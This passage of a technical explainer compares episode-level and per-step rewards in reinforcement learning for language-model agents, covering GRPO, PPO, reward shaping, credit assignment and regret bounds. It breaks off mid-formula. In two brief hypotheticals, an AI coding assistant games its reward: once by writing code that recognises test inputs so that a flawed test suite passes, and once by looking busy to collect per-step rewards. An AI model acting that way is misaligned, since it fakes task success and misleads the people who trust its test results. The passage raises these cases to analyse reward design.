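# Episode-Level and Per-Step Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: How the Choice Shapes What an Agent Learns

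## What is the difference between rewarding an episode and rewarding each step?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. It suits tasks that take a series of decisions, where nobody can supply the right decision at every point but a person or a program can tell a good result from a bad one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and a reward function scores what the agent did. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its expected total reward. The designer can give one reward at the end of an episode, which is a whole attempt at the task, or a reward after each step.

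For example, a coding assistant that runs on a language model might have ten turns to fix a faulty program. In each turn it reads a file, runs a command or edits some code. After the tenth turn a test suite runs, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is an episode, and each turn is a step. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the bug report, the conversation so far and the current program. The assistant sees only part of the state because it has not opened every file. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In this example, the policy is the language model.

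The 1 or 0 after the tenth turn is an episode-level reward, which language model researchers call an outcome reward. If a second model scored each turn as it happened, those scores would be per-step rewards. Researchers call them process rewards when they measure how good each step was.

The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the episode, $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

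The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a single reward at the end, all ten turns have the same return, the test result.

### How a reward changes the policy

Most training methods for language models rest on two quantities. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. For the coding assistant, with its reward of 1 or 0 and no discounting, that is simply the probability that the repair will pass. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then goes back to following its policy. The advantage is the difference:

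$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose that at turn 4 the assistant has a 60% chance of writing a small test that reproduces the bug and a 40% chance of rewriting an unrelated module. Its attempts succeed 60% of the time after it writes the test and 10% of the time after it rewrites the module. The value of the state is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so writing the test has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and rewriting the module has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

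The basic policy-gradient update uses these advantages to change the parameters $\theta$ of the policy, with a small learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + \dots + A_T g_T)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the action at turn $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely in that state. The advantage determines how far to move them, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. As Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the update therefore makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less probable.

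Nobody knows the true advantage during training, so every algorithm has to estimate it or use a substitute. Schulman and colleagues list several substitutes, including the total reward of the episode and the total reward that follows the action. Averaged over enough episodes, both give the same update as the true advantage, but the amount of noise differs. The true advantage gives close to the least noise possible.

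PPO, long the standard algorithm for language models, estimates advantages with a second network that learns the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to give a sensible value at every token (a word or piece of a word) although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, scores each attempt, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

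$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The token index $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every token of attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. If the coding assistant makes eight attempts and two of them pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token in a passing attempt gets about +1.73, and each token in a failing attempt gets about −0.58. Even the tokens of a turn in which the assistant opened the wrong file get +1.73 if the attempt passed. The group has to be fairly large for the comparison to be informative. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

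*DeepSeekMath* also describes a per-step version, in which a process reward model (PRM), trained to score individual steps of a solution, scores every step of every attempt. The algorithm normalises all these scores together, using their mean and standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A token in turn 4 of the repair would get credit for the scores of turns 4 to 10, so training with per-step rewards can still judge a step partly by the steps that follow it.

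### What counts as a step

The coding assistant's steps are turns, but the language model generates each turn one token at a time. In the literature, a "step" can be a token, a line or segment of reasoning, or a whole turn with a tool. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives typical lengths for episodes containing these units.

| Episode | Usual unit of a step | Typical length |
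|---|---|---|
| A single chat answer | Token | About 500 tokens |
| An easy school mathematics problem | Token or line of reasoning | About 500 tokens |
| A hard competition problem | Token or line of reasoning | 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens |
| A task with tools, such as repairing software | Turn | 10 to more than 100 turns; 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens |

In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. The state also depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. When a step is a token, the state is the text so far, and the next state adds that token. When a step is a turn, the next state also depends on the response from a tool or web page, which can vary from one occasion to another.

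Assigning credit to an agent with tools involves working out which turns helped and which tokens mattered within them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VETTA* that most methods work at only one of these levels. Their own method learns separate values for turns and tokens and combines the two in a single update. A claim that a method gives "step-level" feedback is hard to interpret without knowing whether "step" means a turn or a token.

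### Four choices behind one label

The difference between outcome and process rewards involves at least four choices that a designer can make separately, though people often treat it as a single choice.

One is when the reward arrives. The test suite can run once, after turn 10, or it can run after every turn.

The timing of a reward doesn't determine what it measures. If the tests run after every turn, all ten results measure the state of the program rather than whether the assistant worked sensibly. A judge could also read the full transcript after turn 10 and give one grade for how carefully the assistant had worked. That grade would measure the quality of the steps even though it came at the end of the episode.

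The algorithm also has to divide credit for the result among the steps, whatever the result measures. Basic GRPO gives every token equal credit. PPO uses a value network to give more credit to actions after which the expected result improved.

Training also has an optimisation horizon, which is how many steps ahead it counts rewards when judging an action. Schulman and colleagues show that a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 in effect drops consequences that arrive much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later, or about 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. That is ten times the length of the whole repair if each step is a turn, but only a few lines of text if each step is a token. With token steps, the test at the end of a long episode therefore has almost no effect on how training judges the first turns. At $\gamma = 0$, training is myopic, meaning it counts only the immediate reward.

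VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, changes only how the reward is shared among steps. It keeps PPO's reward for a correct final answer but replaces the value network with sampling. From a given point in the solution, it lets the model finish several times and takes the average result as the value of that point. For the coding assistant, this would mean letting it finish ten times from just before turn 4 and ten times from just after. If 4 of the 10 attempts pass from the earlier point and 6 of 10 from the later one, turn 4 gets a credit of about +0.2. The test suite, the moment at which it runs and the horizon don't change. The method needs much more computation, since ten continuations before each of ten turns add a hundred attempts, most of them partial, for every real one. Zhang also cautions that feeding the same text back to a model does not restore an agent's environment,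 so the program's files would also have to be restored to their state at that turn.

*DeepSeekMath* moves from one score per solution to a score per step. This changes when the reward arrives, what it measures and how the algorithm spreads it over the tokens. If the trained model does better afterward, the improvement alone cannot show which change caused it.

Writers easily confuse what a reward measures with how an algorithm divides it among steps. Zhang calls process reward models a credit-assignment mechanism, meaning that they work out how much each step contributed to the final reward. This is right for some of them, such as Math-Shepherd, which the survey describes. Math-Shepherd labels a step as correct if enough sampled continuations from it reach the right answer, so its scores forecast the result. The description fits badly when people have labelled each step by whether it was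 sound, because a careful step can then score well in an attempt that fails, and a lucky guess can score badly in one that passes.

The difference shows when the final test is flawed. Suppose the assistant passes by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A method that divides the test result perfectly among the turns will give the most credit to the turn that wrote this code, because the goal is still to pass the flawed test. A judge that scores individual turns could mark that turn down, but only by applying a standard that the test did not contain, and that standard can have its own flaws.

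### Two ways in which a reward shapes behaviour

A reward can change which policy has the highest expected return. Even when it doesn't, it can change which policy training reaches with the available data and time.

The first can easily happen by accident. Suppose a repair takes at least eight turns of reading and editing, and the designer adds 0.2 for every turn in which the assistant runs the tests, hoping to teach good habits. An assistant that repairs the program and runs the tests twice collects at most 1.4. One that runs the tests ten times and never touches the code collects 2.0, so this is now the best policy, and more training only makes the assistant more likely to find it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that an arbitrary extra reward can alter the optimal policy.

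There is a form of extra reward that cannot. Researchers call the practice of adding rewards along the way reward shaping, and in potential-based shaping the designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is the share of tests currently passing and there is no discounting, an edit that raises the share from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.2, and an edit that breaks those tests again loses 0.2. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every state where an episode ends. Otherwise, an attempt that finished with 90% of the tests passing would keep most of its bonus, and shaping would reward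 partial repairs. With this condition, shaping adds a total of −0.6 to every episode that starts at 0.6, whatever the assistant does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states with its conditions. If the extra reward depends only on the transition from one state to the next, no other form is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it.

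Schulman and colleagues show that potential-based shaping leaves the discounted advantage of every action unchanged under any policy. An algorithm that knew the exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping. Shaping helps because real algorithms have to estimate advantages. If the potential equals the value function, the shaped reward for a single step equals, on average, the advantage of the action, so an optimiser that looked only one step ahead would already push in the right direction. Much of that benefit disappears when the potential is a poor guess at the value function, so learning speed depends on the potential the designer picks. The theorem is about the best policy and does not guarantee that a neural network with a fixed training budget will reach the same policy with and without shaping.

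*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the policy that training reaches can be from the best policy when a reward model scores whole answers. Razin and colleagues call a reward model accurate if it ranks pairs of answers in the right order. An accurate model can still give nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write, and very different scores only to answers it almost never produces, which leaves training with little signal. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the rewards across the answers that the untrained policy gives to each prompt. In a simplified setting, where every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily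 slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

Both proofs assume exact gradients, which nobody has for a real language model, so much of the evidence for the theory has to come from experiments. These used sampled gradients on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their results supported the theory. In some of them, training on a less accurate substitute for the true reward led to better performance on the true reward than training on it directly, because the substitute gave likely answers rewards that were further apart.

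## Why is one reward at the end often a weak training signal?

A single score at the end of an episode is often the closest measure a designer has of the real goal, so training on it usually aims at the right policy, but learning can be slow. Steps that did not contribute to the score still get credit for it, and luck in the rest of the episode can hide the effect of any one step. On hard tasks, nearly all attempts fail and get the same score, which gives the agent little to learn from.

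### Right steps in failed episodes

Suppose a repair takes the coding assistant ten steps. The assistant gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the repair passes only if all ten are right. The probability of passing is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An average episode contains nine right steps, and the episodes that pass contain ten, so the average number of right steps in a failed episode is

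$$\frac{9 - 0.349 \times 10}{0.651} \approx 8.5$$

An algorithm like GRPO, which subtracts the average score and gives every step the same credit, makes all 8.5 of these right steps less likely, along with the 1.5 wrong steps that caused the failure. About 61% of the assistant's right steps occur in failed episodes, so training makes a right step less likely more often than it makes it more likely.

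The update is nonetheless correct on average. To keep the numbers simple, leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that each step in a passing episode gets 1 − 0.349 = +0.651 and each step in a failed one gets −0.349. If a step is right, the other nine are also right with probability 0.387, and the average credit for the step is

$$0.387 \times 0.651 - 0.613 \times 0.349 \approx +0.04$$

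A wrong step always ends in failure, so it gets −0.349 every time. Right steps get many small penalties, but their rewards are larger and slightly outweigh them. The average for each action is its true advantage.

Training sees only a limited number of episodes, so errors in credit may not average out. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines credit assignment as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. It gives the example of a small problem in which the agent makes a series of choices and only the first determines the reward. Under a shared score, the later choices get as much credit as the first in every episode. The effect of that credit on the policy averages zero over many episodes, but in any one batch it pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction.

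In the ten-step repair, the misplaced credit does little harm. If each step is a choice between a right and a wrong action, with its own adjustable parameter, the average push toward the right action at a given step reaches twice its standard error after about 35 episodes. With a separate, perfectly reliable reward for that step, it would take about 28. The gap is small because any wrong step makes the whole repair fail, so no wrong step ever gets positive credit.

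Real agents often make mistakes or waste steps and still succeed. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured how many steps made progress toward the goal during early training on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 steps per attempt. About 22.0% of the steps in failed episodes made progress, while about 65.3% of the steps in successful episodes did not. Some of the steps that made no progress may still have been sensible, since an agent looking for a cup has to open cupboards that turn out to be empty. But if even half of those in successful episodes were wasted, about a third of the steps that training reinforced in those episodes deserved no credit.

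### Luck in the other steps

How much noise the other steps add is easiest to see with a score that is a sum. Suppose the assistant has $n$ separate bugs to fix, one per step, and at the end it gets a single total, $S = X_1 + \dots + X_n$. Each $X_k$ is 1 if step $k$ fixed its bug and 0 if it did not. The steps are independent, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The contribution of step $t$ to the policy-gradient update is

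$$g_t\,(S - b), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the score. Let $b$ be the average total, $n\mu$. The action at step $t$ has no effect on the other bugs, so the expected squared size of the contribution splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t (S-b)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g_t\|^2 (X_t-\mu)^2\big] + (n-1)\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2$$

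The first part comes from the step itself and does not depend on $n$. The second is pure luck, and it grows by the same amount with each additional step in the score. The signal, which is the average contribution, stays the same regardless of episode length. In a long episode, the number of attempts needed to average out the noise is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps.

If the assistant fixes each bug with probability 0.9, then $\sigma^2 = 0.09$. The total over ten bugs has a variance of 0.9, and for any given step, 0.81 of that comes from the other nine steps. Over 100 bugs the variance is 9, and 8.91 of it comes from other steps.

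*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the variance of one step's contribution equals the expected value of $\|g_t\|^2$ times the variance of the return estimate. The proof assumes that $g_t$ and the return estimate are uncorrelated. If that were exactly true, the policy gradient, which is the average of their product, would be zero, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. The formula is still a reasonable approximation when the step's effect is small compared with the other randomness in the return, as it usually is in long episodes.

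The variance of a pass-or-fail score never exceeds 0.25, however many steps the episode has, but in a longer episode each step tends to affect the result less. Suppose the assistant chooses between two actions equally often, and the better one raises the chance of passing from 40% to 45%. By the same standard as before, detecting the difference takes about 1,600 episodes. If the better action raises the chance to only 41%, a fifth of the effect, it takes about 39,000 episodes, roughly 25 times as many.

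Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than with a single turn. The sum of bugs gives the same factor if the ratio is squared signal over variance, or a factor of ten if it is signal over standard deviation. Both figures assume that every turn matters equally. If two turns decide the outcome and the other 98 are routine, the ratio for those two turns is much better.

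### What a baseline can remove

*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reducing this noise without adding much bias as a main practical challenge for policy-gradient methods. The usual first step is a baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the short proof that a baseline which depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged:

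$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so pushing every action by the same amount has no effect on average.

Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise. In the ten-bug example, the average total is 9, and the number multiplying $g_t$ has a mean square of 81.9 without a baseline. Subtracting the average lowers the mean square to 0.9, because almost all the noise came from the totals being far from zero.

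The score still includes the luck of the other steps, and some baselines can remove more of it than others. GRPO's group average is one number for the whole episode, so at step 4 the luck of all nine other steps is still in the score. PPO's value network makes a new prediction in every state. If it were perfect, its prediction at step 4 would already include what had happened in steps 1 to 3, and only the luck of steps 5 to 10 would remain. No baseline of this kind can remove the luck of later steps, because it has to be fixed before those steps happen.

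Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each source of noise matters. They split the variance of the policy gradient into three terms:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_s + \Sigma_a + \Sigma_\tau$$

The term $\Sigma_s$ comes from visiting only some of the possible states, $\Sigma_a$ from trying only one action in each state, and $\Sigma_\tau$ from seeing only one of the many ways the episode could have continued. A baseline changes only $\Sigma_a$. On a simple 100-step task where the agent moved a point mass on a plane, $\Sigma_a$ was by far the largest term without a baseline. Subtracting the value function made $\Sigma_a$ much smaller than $\Sigma_\tau$. The same was true of a simulated humanoid robot when the credit for an action was the full discounted return, so even a perfect baseline that also took the action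 into account would have helped little.

Those results assume a baseline with the correct values. When Tucker and colleagues learned the baseline with a neural network, the variance was much higher. These were control tasks with rewards along the way, so the proportions may differ for a language model with one reward at the end. The split itself holds for any policy gradient of this form. To reduce $\Sigma_\tau$, an algorithm has to either sample more than one continuation or replace some of what happened later with a prediction, which adds bias if the prediction is wrong.

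Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, deliberately created noise from later steps so that they could study it in isolation. Their agent labelled handwritten digits and got a reward of 1 or 0 immediately after each label. Each digit was a fresh random draw, so no label affected later rewards, and the ideal credit for a label was its own reward. They made PPO also credit each label with the rewards for later digits, which could only add noise, over horizons from 1 to 256 steps.

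On this toy task, the extra noise from a longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the power law that relates the training budget to the best model size, and had little effect on the exponent. Hilton and colleagues caution that some of their longer-horizon runs had not trained long enough to measure the exponents cleanly.

### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

On very hard tasks, the scores often don't vary at all. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail, the assistant passes 1% of the time, and GRPO samples eight attempts per group. The probability that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. When that happens, every score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. On average, the algorithm needs about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one group it can learn from.

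A group also gives no signal when all its attempts pass. For a success rate $p$ and $G$ attempts per group, the share of groups with no signal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

The bottom row shows why turning a good agent into a very reliable one takes many attempts. If an assistant fails once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of its groups of eight include a failure to compare with the successes. If it passes every time but wastes half its turns, a pure pass-or-fail reward doesn't train it to waste fewer.

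Larger groups help but require more sampling, and designers can also pick tasks that the current policy passes about half the time. Another problem is that on a hard task with a 1% success rate, nearly all of the few useful groups contain exactly one success. GRPO gives every token of that attempt an advantage of about +2.65, against −0.38 for the tokens of the seven failures. A single example therefore strongly reinforces everything in the successful attempt, including its detours and errors.

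### When the first success is hard to find

When a task needs a long series of right moves, the agent may never succeed. If it picks at random between two moves at each step, and only one is right, it will complete ten steps correctly about once in 1,000 attempts and 30 steps about once in a billion. Until the first success, every attempt gets the same score, so the scores give no information about how to improve the policy. Researchers call this the exploration problem, and they call a reward that is almost always zero a sparse reward.

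Competent agents also rarely earn the final reward when tasks are long. An assistant with a 90% chance of getting each step right passes 35% of ten-step repairs, 0.5% of 50-step repairs, and about one in 38,000 of 100-step repairs. To pass 100-step repairs as often as ten-step ones, it would need to get about 99% of its steps right.

Giving a reward after every step does not by itself provide a useful training signal. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to reach the top of the opposite hill. The agent gets −1 after every step until it reaches the top. Because these rewards are all the same, they give the agent no information about where the goal is until it gets there once. To guide exploration, a per-step reward has to distinguish between better and worse steps before the agent first succeeds.

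### Early work and longer episodes

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the question of credit to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who asked in 1961 how a learning machine could divide the credit for a chess game's single result among the million internal decisions that might have led to it. Minsky thought that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only when the decisions are fairly independent. One of his examples was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write very simple 64-instruction programs. It reinforced individual instructions according to whether the whole program worked, and it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky proposed giving credit to larger units, such as subroutines, and training on a graded series of problems so that the first successes came early.

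In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. One part of the system chose the movements. Another part, the adaptive critic, learned from the failures to evaluate each moment as it happened, the same job PPO's value network does today. Sutton also studied the problem in his 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, and Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a learning algorithm similar to the critic fits into the general theory of sequential decisions. As Barto explained, feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the system has done so far, not just its latest action.

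Language models at first avoided much of this difficulty because their episodes were short. According to Zhang, reinforcement learning for language models in 2022 and 2023 was mainly used to train from human preferences, and an episode was a single chat answer of about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. Software agents were using more than 100,000 tokens per episode in 2025, and, according to Zhang's 2026 survey, the longest agent episodes reach about a million. An episode today can be hundreds of times longer than one from 2022 and still end in one pass-or-fail score.

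The noise has not grown by the same factor, because most tokens are not separate decisions. Once the assistant has decided to open a file, the tokens that spell out the file name add almost no noise. Zhang uses this to explain why equal credit for every token works reasonably well on reasoning problems of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, where only a few decisions are critical. An agent that takes 100 turns makes many more decisions, and its tools' responses add further noise.

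### When a reward at the end is enough

DeepSeek-R1 is also the best-known evidence that one reward at the end of a very long episode can be enough. Zhang recounts that training with GRPO and a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct produced a model capable of long chains of reasoning, without anyone having to label the individual steps. We cannot tell from this result whether step rewards would have achieved the same with fewer attempts.

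End rewards are easy to compute. The coding assistant's tests run once per attempt and return the same kind of result however the assistant went about the repair. Scoring each step would require a person or a second model to read every turn, or extra sampling to estimate how much each turn contributed.

Rewards given at the end of an episode can also be more trustworthy than per-step rewards. A correct final answer or a passing test suite is often easy to verify, whereas it may be unclear whether opening a certain file on turn 3 was a good idea. Zhang's survey examined 42 papers on credit assignment in full, and 32 of them proposed methods that had to handle intermediate steps whose correctness was unavailable or could only be approximated. An agent can collect per-step rewards by looking busy without finishing the task, but it can't collect a reward for a correct answer that way if the final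 check is reliable.

For one reward at the end to be a strong enough signal, the policy has to succeed on some attempts and fail on others. If it succeeds between about 10% and 90% of the time, more than half of groups of eight attempts will include both outcomes, which gives a usable comparison. A model that has already learned a lot from text may start in that range on many mathematics problems, so it doesn't have to search for a first success. Easier tasks can bring a weaker model into the range. The result should also depend heavily on a few decisions. In the two-action example, a step that raised the chance of passing from 10% to 60% would show up after about 11 episodes, compared with 39,000 for a step that changed it by one percentage point.

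The agent must also be able to make enough attempts to average out the noise, so each attempt has to take little time and compute. A short mathematics problem with an automatic answer check easily meets this condition. A software repair that takes 100 turns and runs a slow test suite may not, even if its final test is excellent.

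## Is learning from end-of-episode rewards provably harder?

An agent that sees only totals can sometimes work out what each step was worth. Suppose every episode uses two of three actions, A, B and C, and the final score is the sum of their values. A and B score 3, B and C score 5, and A and C score 4. Adding the three scores counts every action twice, so the three actions together are worth 12 / 2 = 6. Subtracting each pair's score from 6 gives the value of the action missing from that pair, so C = 3, A = 1 and B = 2.

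Working out step rewards from episode totals makes noise worse. If each step reward varies randomly with variance $s^2$, an agent that sees the step rewards in these three episodes gets two readings of A, and their average has variance $s^2/2$. An agent that sees only the totals has to estimate A as (3 + 4 − 5) / 2, which has variance $3s^2/2$, so it needs three times as many episodes for the same precision.

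The method fails if the agent never tries A and C together. A, B and C could then be worth 3, 0 and 5, or they could be worth 0, 3 and 2. If no action is worth less than 0, A and C together could score anything from 2 to 8, so the agent can't tell whether they would beat the 5 it got from B and C.

It also fails if an episode's score isn't the sum of separate rewards for its actions. Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 3, but B earns a bonus of 1 for each other action used with it. The three scores are still 3, 5 and 4, and the agent still concludes that B is worth 2. It can't detect the mistake from those scores alone, and it would predict 6 for an episode with all three actions, which would actually score 7.

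Pass-or-fail scores can be much harder to learn from than scores that count right choices. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two options each. If the score is the number of right choices, the agent can find them all in 11 attempts by changing one choice at a time. If the agent passes only when all ten are right, a failed attempt usually rules out just one of the 1,024 possible combinations.

### Learning from totals

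Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turned the first calculation into a general method. Their agent acts for $H$ steps in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. After episode $k$ it knows which states it visited, which actions it took and the total reward $R_k$. Let $d_k$ count how often each pair of state and action occurred, and let $r$ list the unknown rewards for those pairs. The agent estimates $r$ by least squares:

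$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \left(d_k^\top r - R_k\right)^2 + \lambda \|r\|^2$$

The last term keeps the estimates small where the totals don't determine them.

The agent also has to choose which combinations to try. Researchers measure how well it chooses by its regret, the return it loses over $K$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Efroni and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ when $SA \ge H$, even if the agent has to learn how its actions change the state. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

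With per-step rewards, the best achievable regret is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$. This also grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so agents eventually learn the best policy with either kind of feedback. The bound for episode totals is larger by a factor of $S^{3/2}A\sqrt{H}$, but it's only an upper bound, and Efroni and colleagues left open how much of the difference was unavoidable.

Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, studied a related setting in which the agent knows how actions change the state, but an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next. They proved that the best achievable regret is about $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ when the agent sees only each episode's total reward, provided $SA$ is at least $H^2$, compared with $H\sqrt{SAK}$ when it sees the reward for each step. The extra factor of $H$ means the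 agent needs about $H^2$ times as many episodes to reach the same average regret, or 100 times as many for a ten-step task.

Their proof also explains why an algorithm can use the whole total as credit for one action. Let $U(s,a)$ be the expected total for the entire episode, given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at a certain step. The action value $Q(s,a)$ counts only the rewards from that step onward. The difference is

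$$U(s,a) - Q(s,a) = W(s)$$

where $W(s)$ is the expected reward before the agent reached $s$. The action at $s$ can't change what has already happened, so $W$ is the same for every action, and $U$ and $Q$ rank the actions identically.

Other researchers have extended these results. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) shows that regret still grows as $\sqrt{K}$ in problems where the agent describes states and actions by a list of features, so it doesn't have to learn about each state separately. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the agent knows the transitions and the losses follow a fixed distribution, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of episodes.

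### Learning from one pass or fail

A test suite that returns only pass or fail gives less information than a total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied an agent that gets one such label per episode. They assumed that a list of $d$ features describes each episode $\tau$, and that the probability of passing is a logistic function of a weighted sum of them:

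$$P(\text{pass} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top \phi(\tau)}}$$

The agent knows the features $\phi$ but has to learn the weights $w$. Chatterji and colleagues proved that its regret also grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

The bound contains a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range the model allows. At a pass rate of 50%, the slope is 0.25 and $\kappa$ is 4. If the model allows pass rates as low as 1%, $\kappa$ is about 101, which makes this part of the bound about five times larger and corresponds to about 25 times as many episodes. In the worst case, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the size of the weights. An agent that almost always fails learns little from each failure, as with the groups of identical scores in GRPO.

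The best policy may also depend on the history, but ordinary planning methods assume that the current state is enough. For example, an agent that is already likely to pass should avoid risks, while one that is likely to fail may have nothing to lose by taking them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from pass-or-fail feedback to several grades. It also obtained square-root growth, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that knows the transitions.

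### What a fixed set of attempts can teach

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of past attempts. What it can learn depends on coverage, meaning how well those attempts represent the situations the agent would face under a new policy.

Suppose each past attempt has ten steps, with a random choice between two actions at each step, and the state records only the step number. A new policy always makes the same sequence of choices. Each of those choices appears in about half of the past attempts, but the full sequence appears in only about one in 1,024, so the data cover individual steps well but whole episodes poorly.

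The usual measure of step coverage is

$$C_{sa} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{\text{old}}$ is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. Smaller values mean better coverage. In the example, $C_{sa}$ is 2, while the same ratio for complete episodes is 1,024. With 30 steps, $C_{sa}$ would still be 2, but the ratio for episodes would be about a billion.

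Researchers had expected learning from totals to depend on the larger number, because each total describes a complete episode. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the smaller one is enough. They fit a reward model whose step rewards add up to the observed totals, fill in the missing step rewards with its estimates, and give the result to any offline algorithm designed for step rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the reward model's estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

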